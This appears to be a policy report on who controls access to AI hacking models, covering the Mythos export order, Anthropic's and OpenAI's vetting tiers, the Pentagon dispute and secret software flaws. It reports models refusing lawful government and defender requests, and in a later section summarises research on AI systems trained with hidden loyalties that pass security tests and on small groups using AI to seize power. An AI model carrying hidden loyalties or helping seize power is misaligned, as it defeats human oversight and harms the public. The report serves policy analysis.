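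The loss of trust is harder to measure than the days of lost access. The order alarmed Carney and the French president, who said that dependence was dangerous, but their statements do not show whether Canadian or French customers have since bought less from American developers.

### Encryption and satellites

The earlier American controls on encryption and satellite navigation give some idea of what the excluded do next.

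The spread of knowledge and pressure from American industry helped to end the encryption controls of the 1990s. People who moved between countries took their expertise with them, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect AI researchers to do the same. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) also argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI.

The June order differs from the encryption precedent because nobody can copy a closed model by using it. Washington could have kept foreigners away from Mythos 5 for as long as it liked, but it could not have kept the hacking skill that made the model worth controlling out of their hands for long. By the end of September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Anthropic compared with Mythos Preview. Judging by the encryption precedent, then, a ban on a particular model can hold but lose its value as a threat within months, unless the developer keeps releasing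 better models.

The mere possibility that the United States might deny access to GPS led other countries to build their own satellite navigation systems. Europe paid for Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington, because a single owner's assurances are never fully credible. This precedent suggests that allies will react more strongly over AI, since the United States has actually cut off their access.

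But a model that equals the best American one this year will be behind next year, whereas the Galileo satellite system remained useful as the Americans improved GPS. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of training frontier models has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. On that trend, a country that spent $500 million to catch up would need to spend $1.75 billion the next year to keep up. Most allies are therefore more likely to store open-weight models, with enough chips to run them, than to build an AI equivalent of Galileo.

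A third precedent is COCOM, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their restrictions on technology for the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Allies helped run those controls, an approach Washington did not try in June. Its order instead treated those allies as part of the risk. Woodward and Rogoyski want producer states to offer allies negotiated guarantees of access, which would reduce their incentive to leave and limit what a producer could threaten.

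Some governments may prefer to make concessions in return for access. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a partnership that includes a huge data-centre campus. In that case, the United States made an offer and stated its terms.

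## What companies gain by choosing who gets access

The United Arab Emirates negotiated with a government for access to American technology, but most organisations that want a strong hacking model apply to the company that made it. Anthropic and OpenAI each decide whom to accept, and being able to pay does not guarantee access.

### How Anthropic chose its users

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave more than 40 other organisations access to its Mythos Preview model so they could check critical software they build or maintain. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Once these ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens the model read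 and $125 per million it wrote.

The announcement described the organisations Anthropic wanted but set no specific criteria for access, and it included application instructions only for open-source maintainers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that other organisations spent two months lobbying for access.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and each would have to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name them. The Financial Times, citing a person familiar with the matter, listed 14 of the countries, all friendly to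 the United States. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats the list, which includes France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

Anthropic published proper criteria for access on 6 October, when it merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. The programme has three tiers, two of which involve red teams, which are groups that attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a similar structure.

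| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Anthropic, with the US government |
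| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking patches | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a second approval | The same, with OpenAI's strongest hacking model | OpenAI |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires a company's own red team to prove that the company has a serious security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. The team must also show that its testers are qualified. A small testing firm without industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence such as a client reference. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days.

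Such rules favour established firms, but a rejected applicant can also learn from them what to change. The top tier is less predictable because Anthropic sets no target date for those decisions and reviews each application with the US government. Glasswing's existing members moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

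Anthropic tested its access tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten simulated hacking operations. Without approval, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded under Defense Access and 34 under Red Team Access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6 percent of the time with no safeguards. Red Team Access therefore gives an approved customer nearly all of the model's hacking skill. The low score under Defense Access is a poor measure of its value to defenders, since Anthropic does not mean that tier to allow attacks.

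### OpenAI's tiers and the limits on Astra

OpenAI began offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users in April. On 10 August it released GPT-5.6-Cyber and divided Daybreak into Blue and Red, and on 5 November it added GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave GPT-6 Cyber to only a small number of approved customers because of fears of misuse.

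OpenAI sets different limits on GPT-6 Astra for different customers. It had said in August that it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level of hacking skill, the highest in its safety rules. The public version therefore reviews and patches code but refuses to write even a demonstration exploit, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Astra refuses fewer requests only for organisations that OpenAI has approved for Daybreak Red, and approval for Daybreak Blue alone is not enough. The same rule applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved AISI's hardest range with its safeguards off.

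OpenAI's published criteria are vaguer than Anthropic's. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity field. That last factor could justify accepting or refusing almost anyone. OpenAI also says that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access.

Google used Mythos Preview as a launch partner in Anthropic's scheme and sold it to other participants through its cloud, as Amazon and Microsoft did. The Chinese developer Zhipu restricted access by date instead, delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

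### Three applicants

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, seemed to get access early. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that ENISA and NATO had received access by 2 June. But reports in September described months of talks before ENISA could test Mythos 5. Both accounts may be right, because the June expansion concerned the older Mythos Preview. The US order in June and the talks that followed delayed foreign access to Mythos 5, so ENISA's wait is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done on its own.

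ENISA may also have had an alternative to Mythos 5. The news aggregator Particle News says the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI would give EU cyber teams GPT-5.5-Cyber to evaluate, though other reports have not corroborated this. There is no public sign that Anthropic asked the EU for a concession in return for access to Mythos 5.

A member of a Chinese think tank had no such talks, and Anthropic turned down their request for access in April. In its Glasswing announcement that month, Anthropic named China among the states behind serious cyberattacks and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. The refusal fits that position, but Anthropic is not known to have offered any terms for granting access.

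By contrast, regulators encouraged banks to use Mythos Preview early. JPMorgan Chase was a launch partner. Anthropic reports that the model helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an intruder took over a customer's email account. Regulators' encouragement helps a seller a great deal, because a bank without the model may worry about what its supervisor will say after a breach. That makes being refused access more serious for the bank, even if Anthropic makes no threat.

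### Revenue

Neither company publishes what it earns from hacking capability alone, but prices give some idea of its market power. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, 68 percent less than the price announced for Mythos Preview in April. Reading ten million tokens and writing one million would have cost $375 then and costs $120 now. *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), on the listing site TrustList, gives prices of $20 and $100 for GPT-6 Cyber, so the same job would cost $300. Models need different numbers of tokens for the same work, so these figures do not show which model is the better value.

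A company whose customers had no alternative would have had little reason to cut its price by two-thirds. Competition or lower running costs could explain the cut.

Growth in the companies' total sales is poor evidence of how much they gain from hacking capability. Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, raised the score on one programming test from 32.4 to 49.1 percent and improved at office work and operating a computer. Customers who buy it for those tasks are paying for a model whose hacking skills Anthropic has mostly blocked. Sales of Mythos alone would also be misleading, because biologists use it too and some security teams would otherwise have bought an ordinary model.

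The companies have also given a lot away. Anthropic's credits averaged as much as $2 million per organisation across the first 50 or so. In August Anthropic launched a $35 million fund for open-source software, described in its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), and in October it started a programme that sends its engineers to work with the defenders of power grids and water systems. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion initiative for defenders of such infrastructure, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Free use can both serve the public and win customers who will pay later.

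Restricting access to a model also advertises it. In a draft post that it accidentally made public in March, Anthropic called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Fortune (2026) reported that news of the model rattled the cybersecurity industry, and discussed the share prices of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Both companies were launch partners a few weeks later.

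### Lock-in

Security companies are the customers most likely to become dependent, because they may build the model into products that thousands of clients rely on, while a bank uses it on its own systems. Anthropic requires separate approval for each such product or service and may revoke a company's access for serving clients without approval. It does not yet approve products that let customers instruct the model directly.

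Anthropic also competes with security companies by selling Claude Security, a tool for finding and fixing flaws that runs on Mythos 5.2. An earlier version using the public model Opus 4.8 helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic can therefore decide how soon competitors get the model that Claude Security uses. There is no public evidence that it has delayed a competitor for commercial reasons, but a security company planning next year's product has to consider the possibility.

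OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak access or build it into their products, and directs firms that want to do either to a separate partner programme. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco among the partners. CrowdStrike and Cisco were also launch partners of Glasswing. Companies of that size can keep two suppliers, which limits what either supplier can ask of them. A smaller company that has passed one supplier's checks and adapted its product to one model would find it harder to switch.

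### Contact with governments and influence over rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both gained early conversations with officials. In April OpenAI spent a week briefing federal agencies, state governments and the Five Eyes allies on its new cyber product, and demonstrated it to about 50 government defenders in Washington, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Anthropic was also discussing Mythos Preview with American officials.

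Those conversations did not protect Anthropic from the June order. They may have helped OpenAI, but only because it was on better terms with the government than Anthropic was. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that on 22 June, while Anthropic's situation was still unresolved, OpenAI released a more capable and more permissive version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted users.

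Influence over rules is harder to trace. OpenAI has published a five-part plan for cyber defence that drew on talks with federal and state officials and includes coordination between government and industry. Anthropic invited other developers to help set industry standards and planned to recommend how to report flaws, update software and automate patching. A developer that has spent months watching large firms use its model knows more about these subjects than most regulators, but its proposals will also tend to suit the way it already works.

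President Trump signed a scaled-back executive order on AI security hours after Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, CyberScoop reports. Nobody has shown that the expansion affected the order. The timing is the only suggestive date, and it is weak evidence because such an order takes more than a few hours to prepare.

### Knowledge of customers' weaknesses

When a model searches a bank's software for flaws, it leaves a record of what it found. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse, and its staff may review requests that its automated checks flag.

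Public figures suggest that Anthropic learns less about customers' weaknesses from their sessions than it could. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, a total Anthropic based on 33 reports from a survey of its partners. If it had been counting flaws by reading partners' sessions, it probably would not have needed a survey. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the company expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, which suggests that it does not have a full count.

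Some of the largest customers can also avoid the 30-day rule. Those with an existing exemption may use the programme without Anthropic keeping their data, and Anthropic plans to let eligible companies store the data on systems they control, where automated checks would run.

Records of how skilled testers work may be more valuable than the list of flaws the testers find. They show how experts plan an attack and judge its results, which is useful for training the next model. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI told customers they can still opt out of having their Daybreak use go into training. It is unclear how many do. OpenAI may learn from customers who leave the setting alone, so each accepted customer could help it stay ahead.

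### Too few defenders, or a head start

The security technologist Bruce Schneier objects that a few dozen firms cannot replace the wider research community. Large companies look mainly at the software they own. Independent researchers choose unusual targets, check one another's claims, and often work on products whose makers don't want to hear from them. A list of approved partners leaves out most of these researchers.

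The companies reply that attackers will soon have similar models, so defenders should get them first. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues for giving trusted defenders the models before attackers use such tools on a large scale. Some evidence supports this argument. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Palo Alto Networks shipped over five times as many patches as usual in one release. The first 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June.

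Restricting access to Mythos Preview gave partners head starts of different lengths. By 29 September, when Anthropic acknowledged that open-weight models had caught up with it, the first partners had had access for 25 weeks and those admitted on 2 June for 17. Security teams that applied after the October changes had no head start over attackers with GLM-5.3, although they got a stronger model, Mythos 5.1.

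Since then, Anthropic has accepted part of Schneier's criticism in practice. Individual researchers, open-source maintainers and bug hunters can now apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. When it announced free scans for open-source projects, it also admitted that Glasswing has not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026). Individuals still cannot apply for the tier that allows exploit writing, although an independent researcher may need an exploit to convince a sceptical software maker that a flaw is serious.

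Defenders with access have complaints too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Some researchers told TechCrunch that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Their complaint is strongest for work on exploits, where refusals slow them down while attackers' models don't refuse.

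### Leverage or ordinary selling

A developer is more likely to have leverage over its customers if they cannot go to a rival and if it has asked them for something apart from payment. Selling to some customers and refusing others does not by itself give it leverage.

Because OpenAI and Anthropic offer comparable models, each has much less leverage over a customer that both would accept. But they use similar criteria, so if one rejects a customer, the other may well do the same. In a hypothetical case, a testing firm would lose $10 million a year without the best model, and a rival's model would recover $9 million of that. If the rival is 90 percent likely to accept the firm, the firm's expected loss from being refused the best model is $1.9 million a year. If the chance is only 20 percent because both companies distrust the same sort of applicant, the expected loss is $8.2 million. Firms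 with the weakest credentials therefore have the most to lose by annoying either supplier.

Both companies ask customers for more than money. Anthropic's Red Team Access requires background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant logins from 15 December. Customers presumably change how they work to meet these conditions, which is a small form of leverage. But the conditions all concern safe use of the model. Demanding that a customer drop a competitor or support a law would go beyond that, and neither company is publicly known to have done so. Private demands would be hard to detect, especially while Anthropic keeps most members' names secret.

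Anthropic's rules have also put some commercial pressure on Amazon, which distributes its models, to change its Bedrock service. Approved customers normally have to let people at Anthropic review flagged requests, which Bedrock does not yet support. Until it does, or until the new data-storage arrangement is ready, most Bedrock customers cannot use the Cyber Verification Program there, while Google's and Microsoft's cloud customers can. In the meantime, Bedrock customers can use OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber if OpenAI approves them for Daybreak Red.

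## Who directs the models, governments or companies

Anthropic can keep some of Amazon's customers waiting, but the United States government can put pressure on Anthropic because it buys from the company, regulates it and enforces export law. In June 2026 Anthropic made concessions to the Commerce Department within 18 days to end the export order on its models. But it refused a Pentagon demand in February and was still refusing in late November.

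### The quarrel with the Pentagon

The American military was using Claude on classified systems before its dispute with Anthropic began. In January 2026 Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, demanded that all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted that the military not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision, or for mass surveillance inside the United States.

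Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel the company to supply Claude on his terms. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was indispensable.

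Hegseth carried out the first threat. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the formal decision came on 3 March and barred Anthropic's products from the supply chain for the department's contracts. President Trump separately told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave them six months to remove it from existing systems.

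The Pentagon argues that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools, and that a model that refuses an instruction during an operation could lead to deaths. Emil Michael, its technology chief, describes Anthropic's limits as much wider than the company does. In a television interview on 20 November, which Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) transcribes, he said the company's terms rule out managing a battlefield and developing weapons.

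Anthropic's best reply is that the department could have let the contract lapse and bought from another company. The designation went further by restricting what other companies could use in their work for the Pentagon. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's warning that American firms now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts ruled differently on the designation made under each. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation under the first law, which defines a supply-chain risk by what an "adversary" might do. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply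 Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the majority did not need to find bad intent.

Part of the majority's reasoning was that researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude and been turned down, and that the company had warned that a possible operation would break its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since fixed the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

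On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

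### The NSA's exception

The Pentagon was less strict in practice than in court. In April, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two sources who said the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's signals-intelligence arm, was using Mythos Preview. Security Boulevard's *NSA confirms use of Anthropic's Mythos despite Pentagon blacklist* (2026) relies on the same sources, so "confirms" in its title is an overstatement. In *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026), Reuters said it could not verify the story and that the agency did not immediately comment.

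Michael's statements make it plausible. In May he called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because of its ability to find and patch flaws. Parts of the NSA reportedly lost access later in the year, as the department worked towards a 30 September deadline for ending its dealings with Anthropic. When an interviewer asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael ruled out "war activities" and supply-chain work, but he did not rule out some defensive use.

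If the reports are right, the Pentagon valued the hacking model enough to make an exception to its own ban. Anthropic could have used this dependence to bargain, for example by granting the NSA access only if the designation ended. It is not known to have done so, and the designation stayed in place.

### What each side gave up

By December neither side had given way on the original demand. Anthropic kept its two limits and says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though no court has checked that figure. The company still raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest stock-market listing so far, so investors evidently did not regard the loss as crippling.

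The Pentagon did not get the contract terms it wanted and had to replace a system it was using in a war. It relied on Claude for operations against Iran even after the talks collapsed. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) puts the end of that process about seven months after the designation. Anthropic's leverage over the Pentagon could have lasted no longer than that, and Amodei had promised in February to help with a smooth transition.

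Civilian buyers have been easier to keep. On 1 December, Mythos 5.2 became available to approved American public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Approved customers can use it there on work subject to American arms-export rules. One selling point is a claim by Booz Allen, a large government contractor, that a single analyst using Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that would previously have taken a larger team months.

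The formula for yielding explains why Anthropic conceded in June but not in February. The export order cut off every customer from its two best models, while the Pentagon's designation mainly threatened sales tied to defence work. Anthropic could also meet the June demands without changing its principles, but the Pentagon wanted it to give up limits it had defended in public, at some risk to its reputation with staff and customers.

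### American instruments, from weak to strong

The table ranks the main means by which Washington can direct a developer, starting with the weakest.

| Instrument | What it governs | Who decides | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | A company's internal controls and audits | The company | No legal penalty |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Government testing before release | The company, once the NSA's director has said which models qualify | No legal penalty |
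| Approval of customers, since June 2026 | Who may use the strongest models | Officials and the company | Unstated |
| Supply-chain exclusion, March 2026 | Use in defence contracts | The head of the Pentagon | Lost defence business |
| Export licence, June 2026 | Foreigners' access | The Commerce Department | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Defense Production Act, threatened in February 2026 | Priority for government orders | The president | Fines or prison |

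The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) tells agencies to set up classified tests of models' hacking skill, and the NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from the Congressional Research Service, notes that earlier agreements gave a federal standards agency access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Those agreements did not include every frontier developer.

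Companies helped to weaken the order before Trump signed it. He cancelled a signing ceremony in May after several technology executives reportedly objected, and the version he later signed was narrower, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Section 3 states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing of new models, but this limits only the powers that section 3 creates. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary scheme therefore has to consider what officials could do under other laws.

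The government has kept the framework's details private. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes an August White House meeting with the large developers and discontent among smaller ones. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. Companies that cannot read the rules have more trouble telling a standard request from special treatment.

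Government approval of AI companies' customers has little basis in published policy. The executive order mentions joint selection of partners, but OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers in late June after a request from officials. There is no published penalty for refusing such a request, though by then every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. Anthropic also reviews applicants for its most permissive access tier with the government. These arrangements give officials some say over a company's customers without a formal decision that a rejected applicant could challenge.

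Trump and six executives, including Amodei, signed the White House accord on 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* lists the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have since promised to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year.

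The accord leaves open whether Congress should turn these steps into law. Until then, the strongest power that Washington has threatened but not used against a developer is the Defense Production Act. Most of the act's provisions lapse unless Congress renews them. An order to supply Claude as it exists, without the contractual limits, would be easier to defend in court than an order to retrain the model to stop refusing, because retraining would require Anthropic to make a product it does not sell.

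### China's hold on its developers

Anthropic could sue the Pentagon and win half of its case, but a Chinese developer has little prospect of doing the same against its own government, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and other rules require companies to report software flaws to the government.

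Beijing can also influence who owns a developer, sometimes even after the company has moved abroad. In January 2026 its commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with rules on technology exports and overseas investment.

The Chinese government also has power through export law. In 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies, so any sale that included them would need government approval. Officials have reportedly discussed restricting exports of China's top AI models as well. Such a rule would make foreign users less sure of getting newer Chinese models, which appeal to them partly because nobody can switch them off.

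Security firms have the closest ties to the state, but even those with such ties do not always act on its orders. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged two Chinese police officers and employees of i-Soon, a private Chinese hacking contractor. They alleged that i-Soon broke into some targets at the request of Chinese security agencies and into others on its own initiative, hoping to sell what it stole. It allegedly charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox. The state was a customer in a market with several competing suppliers.

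Strong AI models could fit into the same market. Zhipu developed GLM-5.3's security skills with several Chinese security firms, and the United States has put both Zhipu and the security company 360 on its trade blacklist. Neither fact proves that Chinese intelligence agencies direct the model's development. Anyone can download the published version, so the agencies would need Zhipu's cooperation only for early access, unpublished models or expert help.

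### When a company can say no

A developer can resist a government if the government would lose something by punishing it. Skilled staff may provide this protection, since researchers who dislike an official demand can move to a rival. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief in support of Anthropic. Microsoft, which sells Claude to its own customers, also backed Anthropic in court. There is no public evidence that either intervention softened the Pentagon's position, though they may have made it riskier for officials to try the same thing with a second developer.

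Foreign customers also help a developer by giving it income that does not depend on American contracts, and their governments complain when Washington interferes, as Canada's did in June. But relying on these customers is a weakness, because an export order can cut them all off at once.

Having interchangeable competitors weakens a company's position more than anything else. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of four developers has an independent 50 percent chance of refusing a military demand. A government that depends on one of them has a 50 percent chance of going without, but if it can ask all four, the chance that they all refuse is about 6 percent. The calculation changes if the companies agree on a common limit, because their refusals are then no longer independent.

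OpenAI's contracts suggest that such a limit partly exists. In July, the company said they exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon rejected similar wording from Anthropic. One explanation for why it accepted OpenAI's terms is that they leave officials more room for interpretation. OpenAI has said that companies should help to inform such decisions, "not make them alone". Another explanation is that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, as Judge Lin concluded. The appeals court disagreed and attributed Anthropic's designation to the refusal of a contract term.

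The government can now use procurement to put similar pressure on other American suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the September ruling may let the government use a tool meant for compromised suppliers against domestic companies whose restrictions get in its way. If the ruling stands, a developer that receives a similar demand will have more reason than Anthropic had in February to expect the government to carry out its threat. George Washington University's *The NSA's Continued Use of Anthropic* (2026) includes procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman's argument that contracts, rather than laws, are increasingly setting the rules for military AI. Legislators and the public usually have no part in negotiating those contracts.

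### Small groups with exclusive access

If a company and a government can each refuse the other, that may also protect everyone else from misuse by either. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine what could happen if that protection failed. They note that anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, who may refuse or warn others. AI systems that surpass people at this work could remove that need, even in an established democracy.

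"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI project could train systems with hidden loyalties, which pass security tests and later act for those leaders. Or a few senior people in a company or government could keep the strongest capabilities for themselves, including hacking, weapons design and strategy, and use them to build up power until they could take over.

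A rough calculation illustrates the third route. Suppose an illegal hacking campaign against domestic opponents needs 500 specialists, each with an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.99^500, or less than 1 percent. If AI does most of the work and ten people are enough, the chance rises to about 90 percent. The chances would not really be independent, and a model's activity records could also expose the plot. Even so, a campaign with fewer participants has fewer people who can object.

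The American arrangements already create short periods of exclusive access. A developer has a new model before anyone else, and under the June order the government may have it for up to 30 days before other partners, through a framework the public cannot read. The Pentagon dispute involves the other two routes. The appeals court accepted that a developer can influence a model through training, and a developer could also use training to give a model a hidden loyalty. Anthropic's refusals, which the Pentagon treats as a defect, provide some of the same check as an official who will not carry out an order. But the same refusal could protect citizens from unlawful surveillance or endanger soldiers in a lawful battle.

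One objection is that hacking alone is not enough to seize a country, because a group that disabled its opponents' computers would still need people or machines to hold buildings and enforce orders. Today's models have also not yet shown that they can reliably break into well-defended networks. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with much more capable systems, so current test results neither confirm nor refute their argument.

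Competition is a stronger objection. If several developers have similar models and open-weight models follow within months, no small group keeps exclusive access for long. The authors answer that AI could speed up AI research enough for one project to pull far ahead. If that happened, the lags measured in 2026 would be a poor guide to how long its lead would last.

Their remedies include sharing strong systems among several bodies, auditing them for hidden loyalties and buying government AI from several independent suppliers. The Pentagon has moved towards using several suppliers, although it did so to replace Anthropic. Each additional organisation with a strong hacking model could misuse it or let someone steal it, but giving access to courts, legislatures and outside auditors would add far less of that risk than publishing the weights. The controls in the White House accord concern how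 models behave and do not mention misuse by the people in charge of them.

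## Knowing about flaws before they are fixed

A small group with the only copy of a strong hacking model would be the only people who knew about the flaws it found. Whoever finds a flaw first can report it to the software's maker, keep it secret or use it in an attack. The finder can exploit a secret flaw until someone patches it, but loses exclusive knowledge of it when someone else finds it. The finder's gain from secret flaws therefore depends largely on how long they stay secret.

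### How long secrets lasted before AI

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a report from the American research institute RAND, examines 207 exploits that a private group gathered between 2002 and 2016. It treats the group as a stand-in for a government's hackers and estimates that the exploits stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. The Intercept (2017) reported that severe flaws were no more likely to be fixed quickly than minor ones, though Ablon warns that there were too few data to show such differences.

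RAND also measured how often outsiders found and published a flaw that the group was keeping secret. This happened to 0.87 percent of the flaws over 90 days, 5.7 percent over a year, and 40 percent over all 14 years. A flaw can also disappear without anyone else finding it, for example when programmers rewrite the code that contains it.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got higher figures from public records. They counted how many of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, had at least two independent finders.

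| Software | Period | Flaws | Found more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
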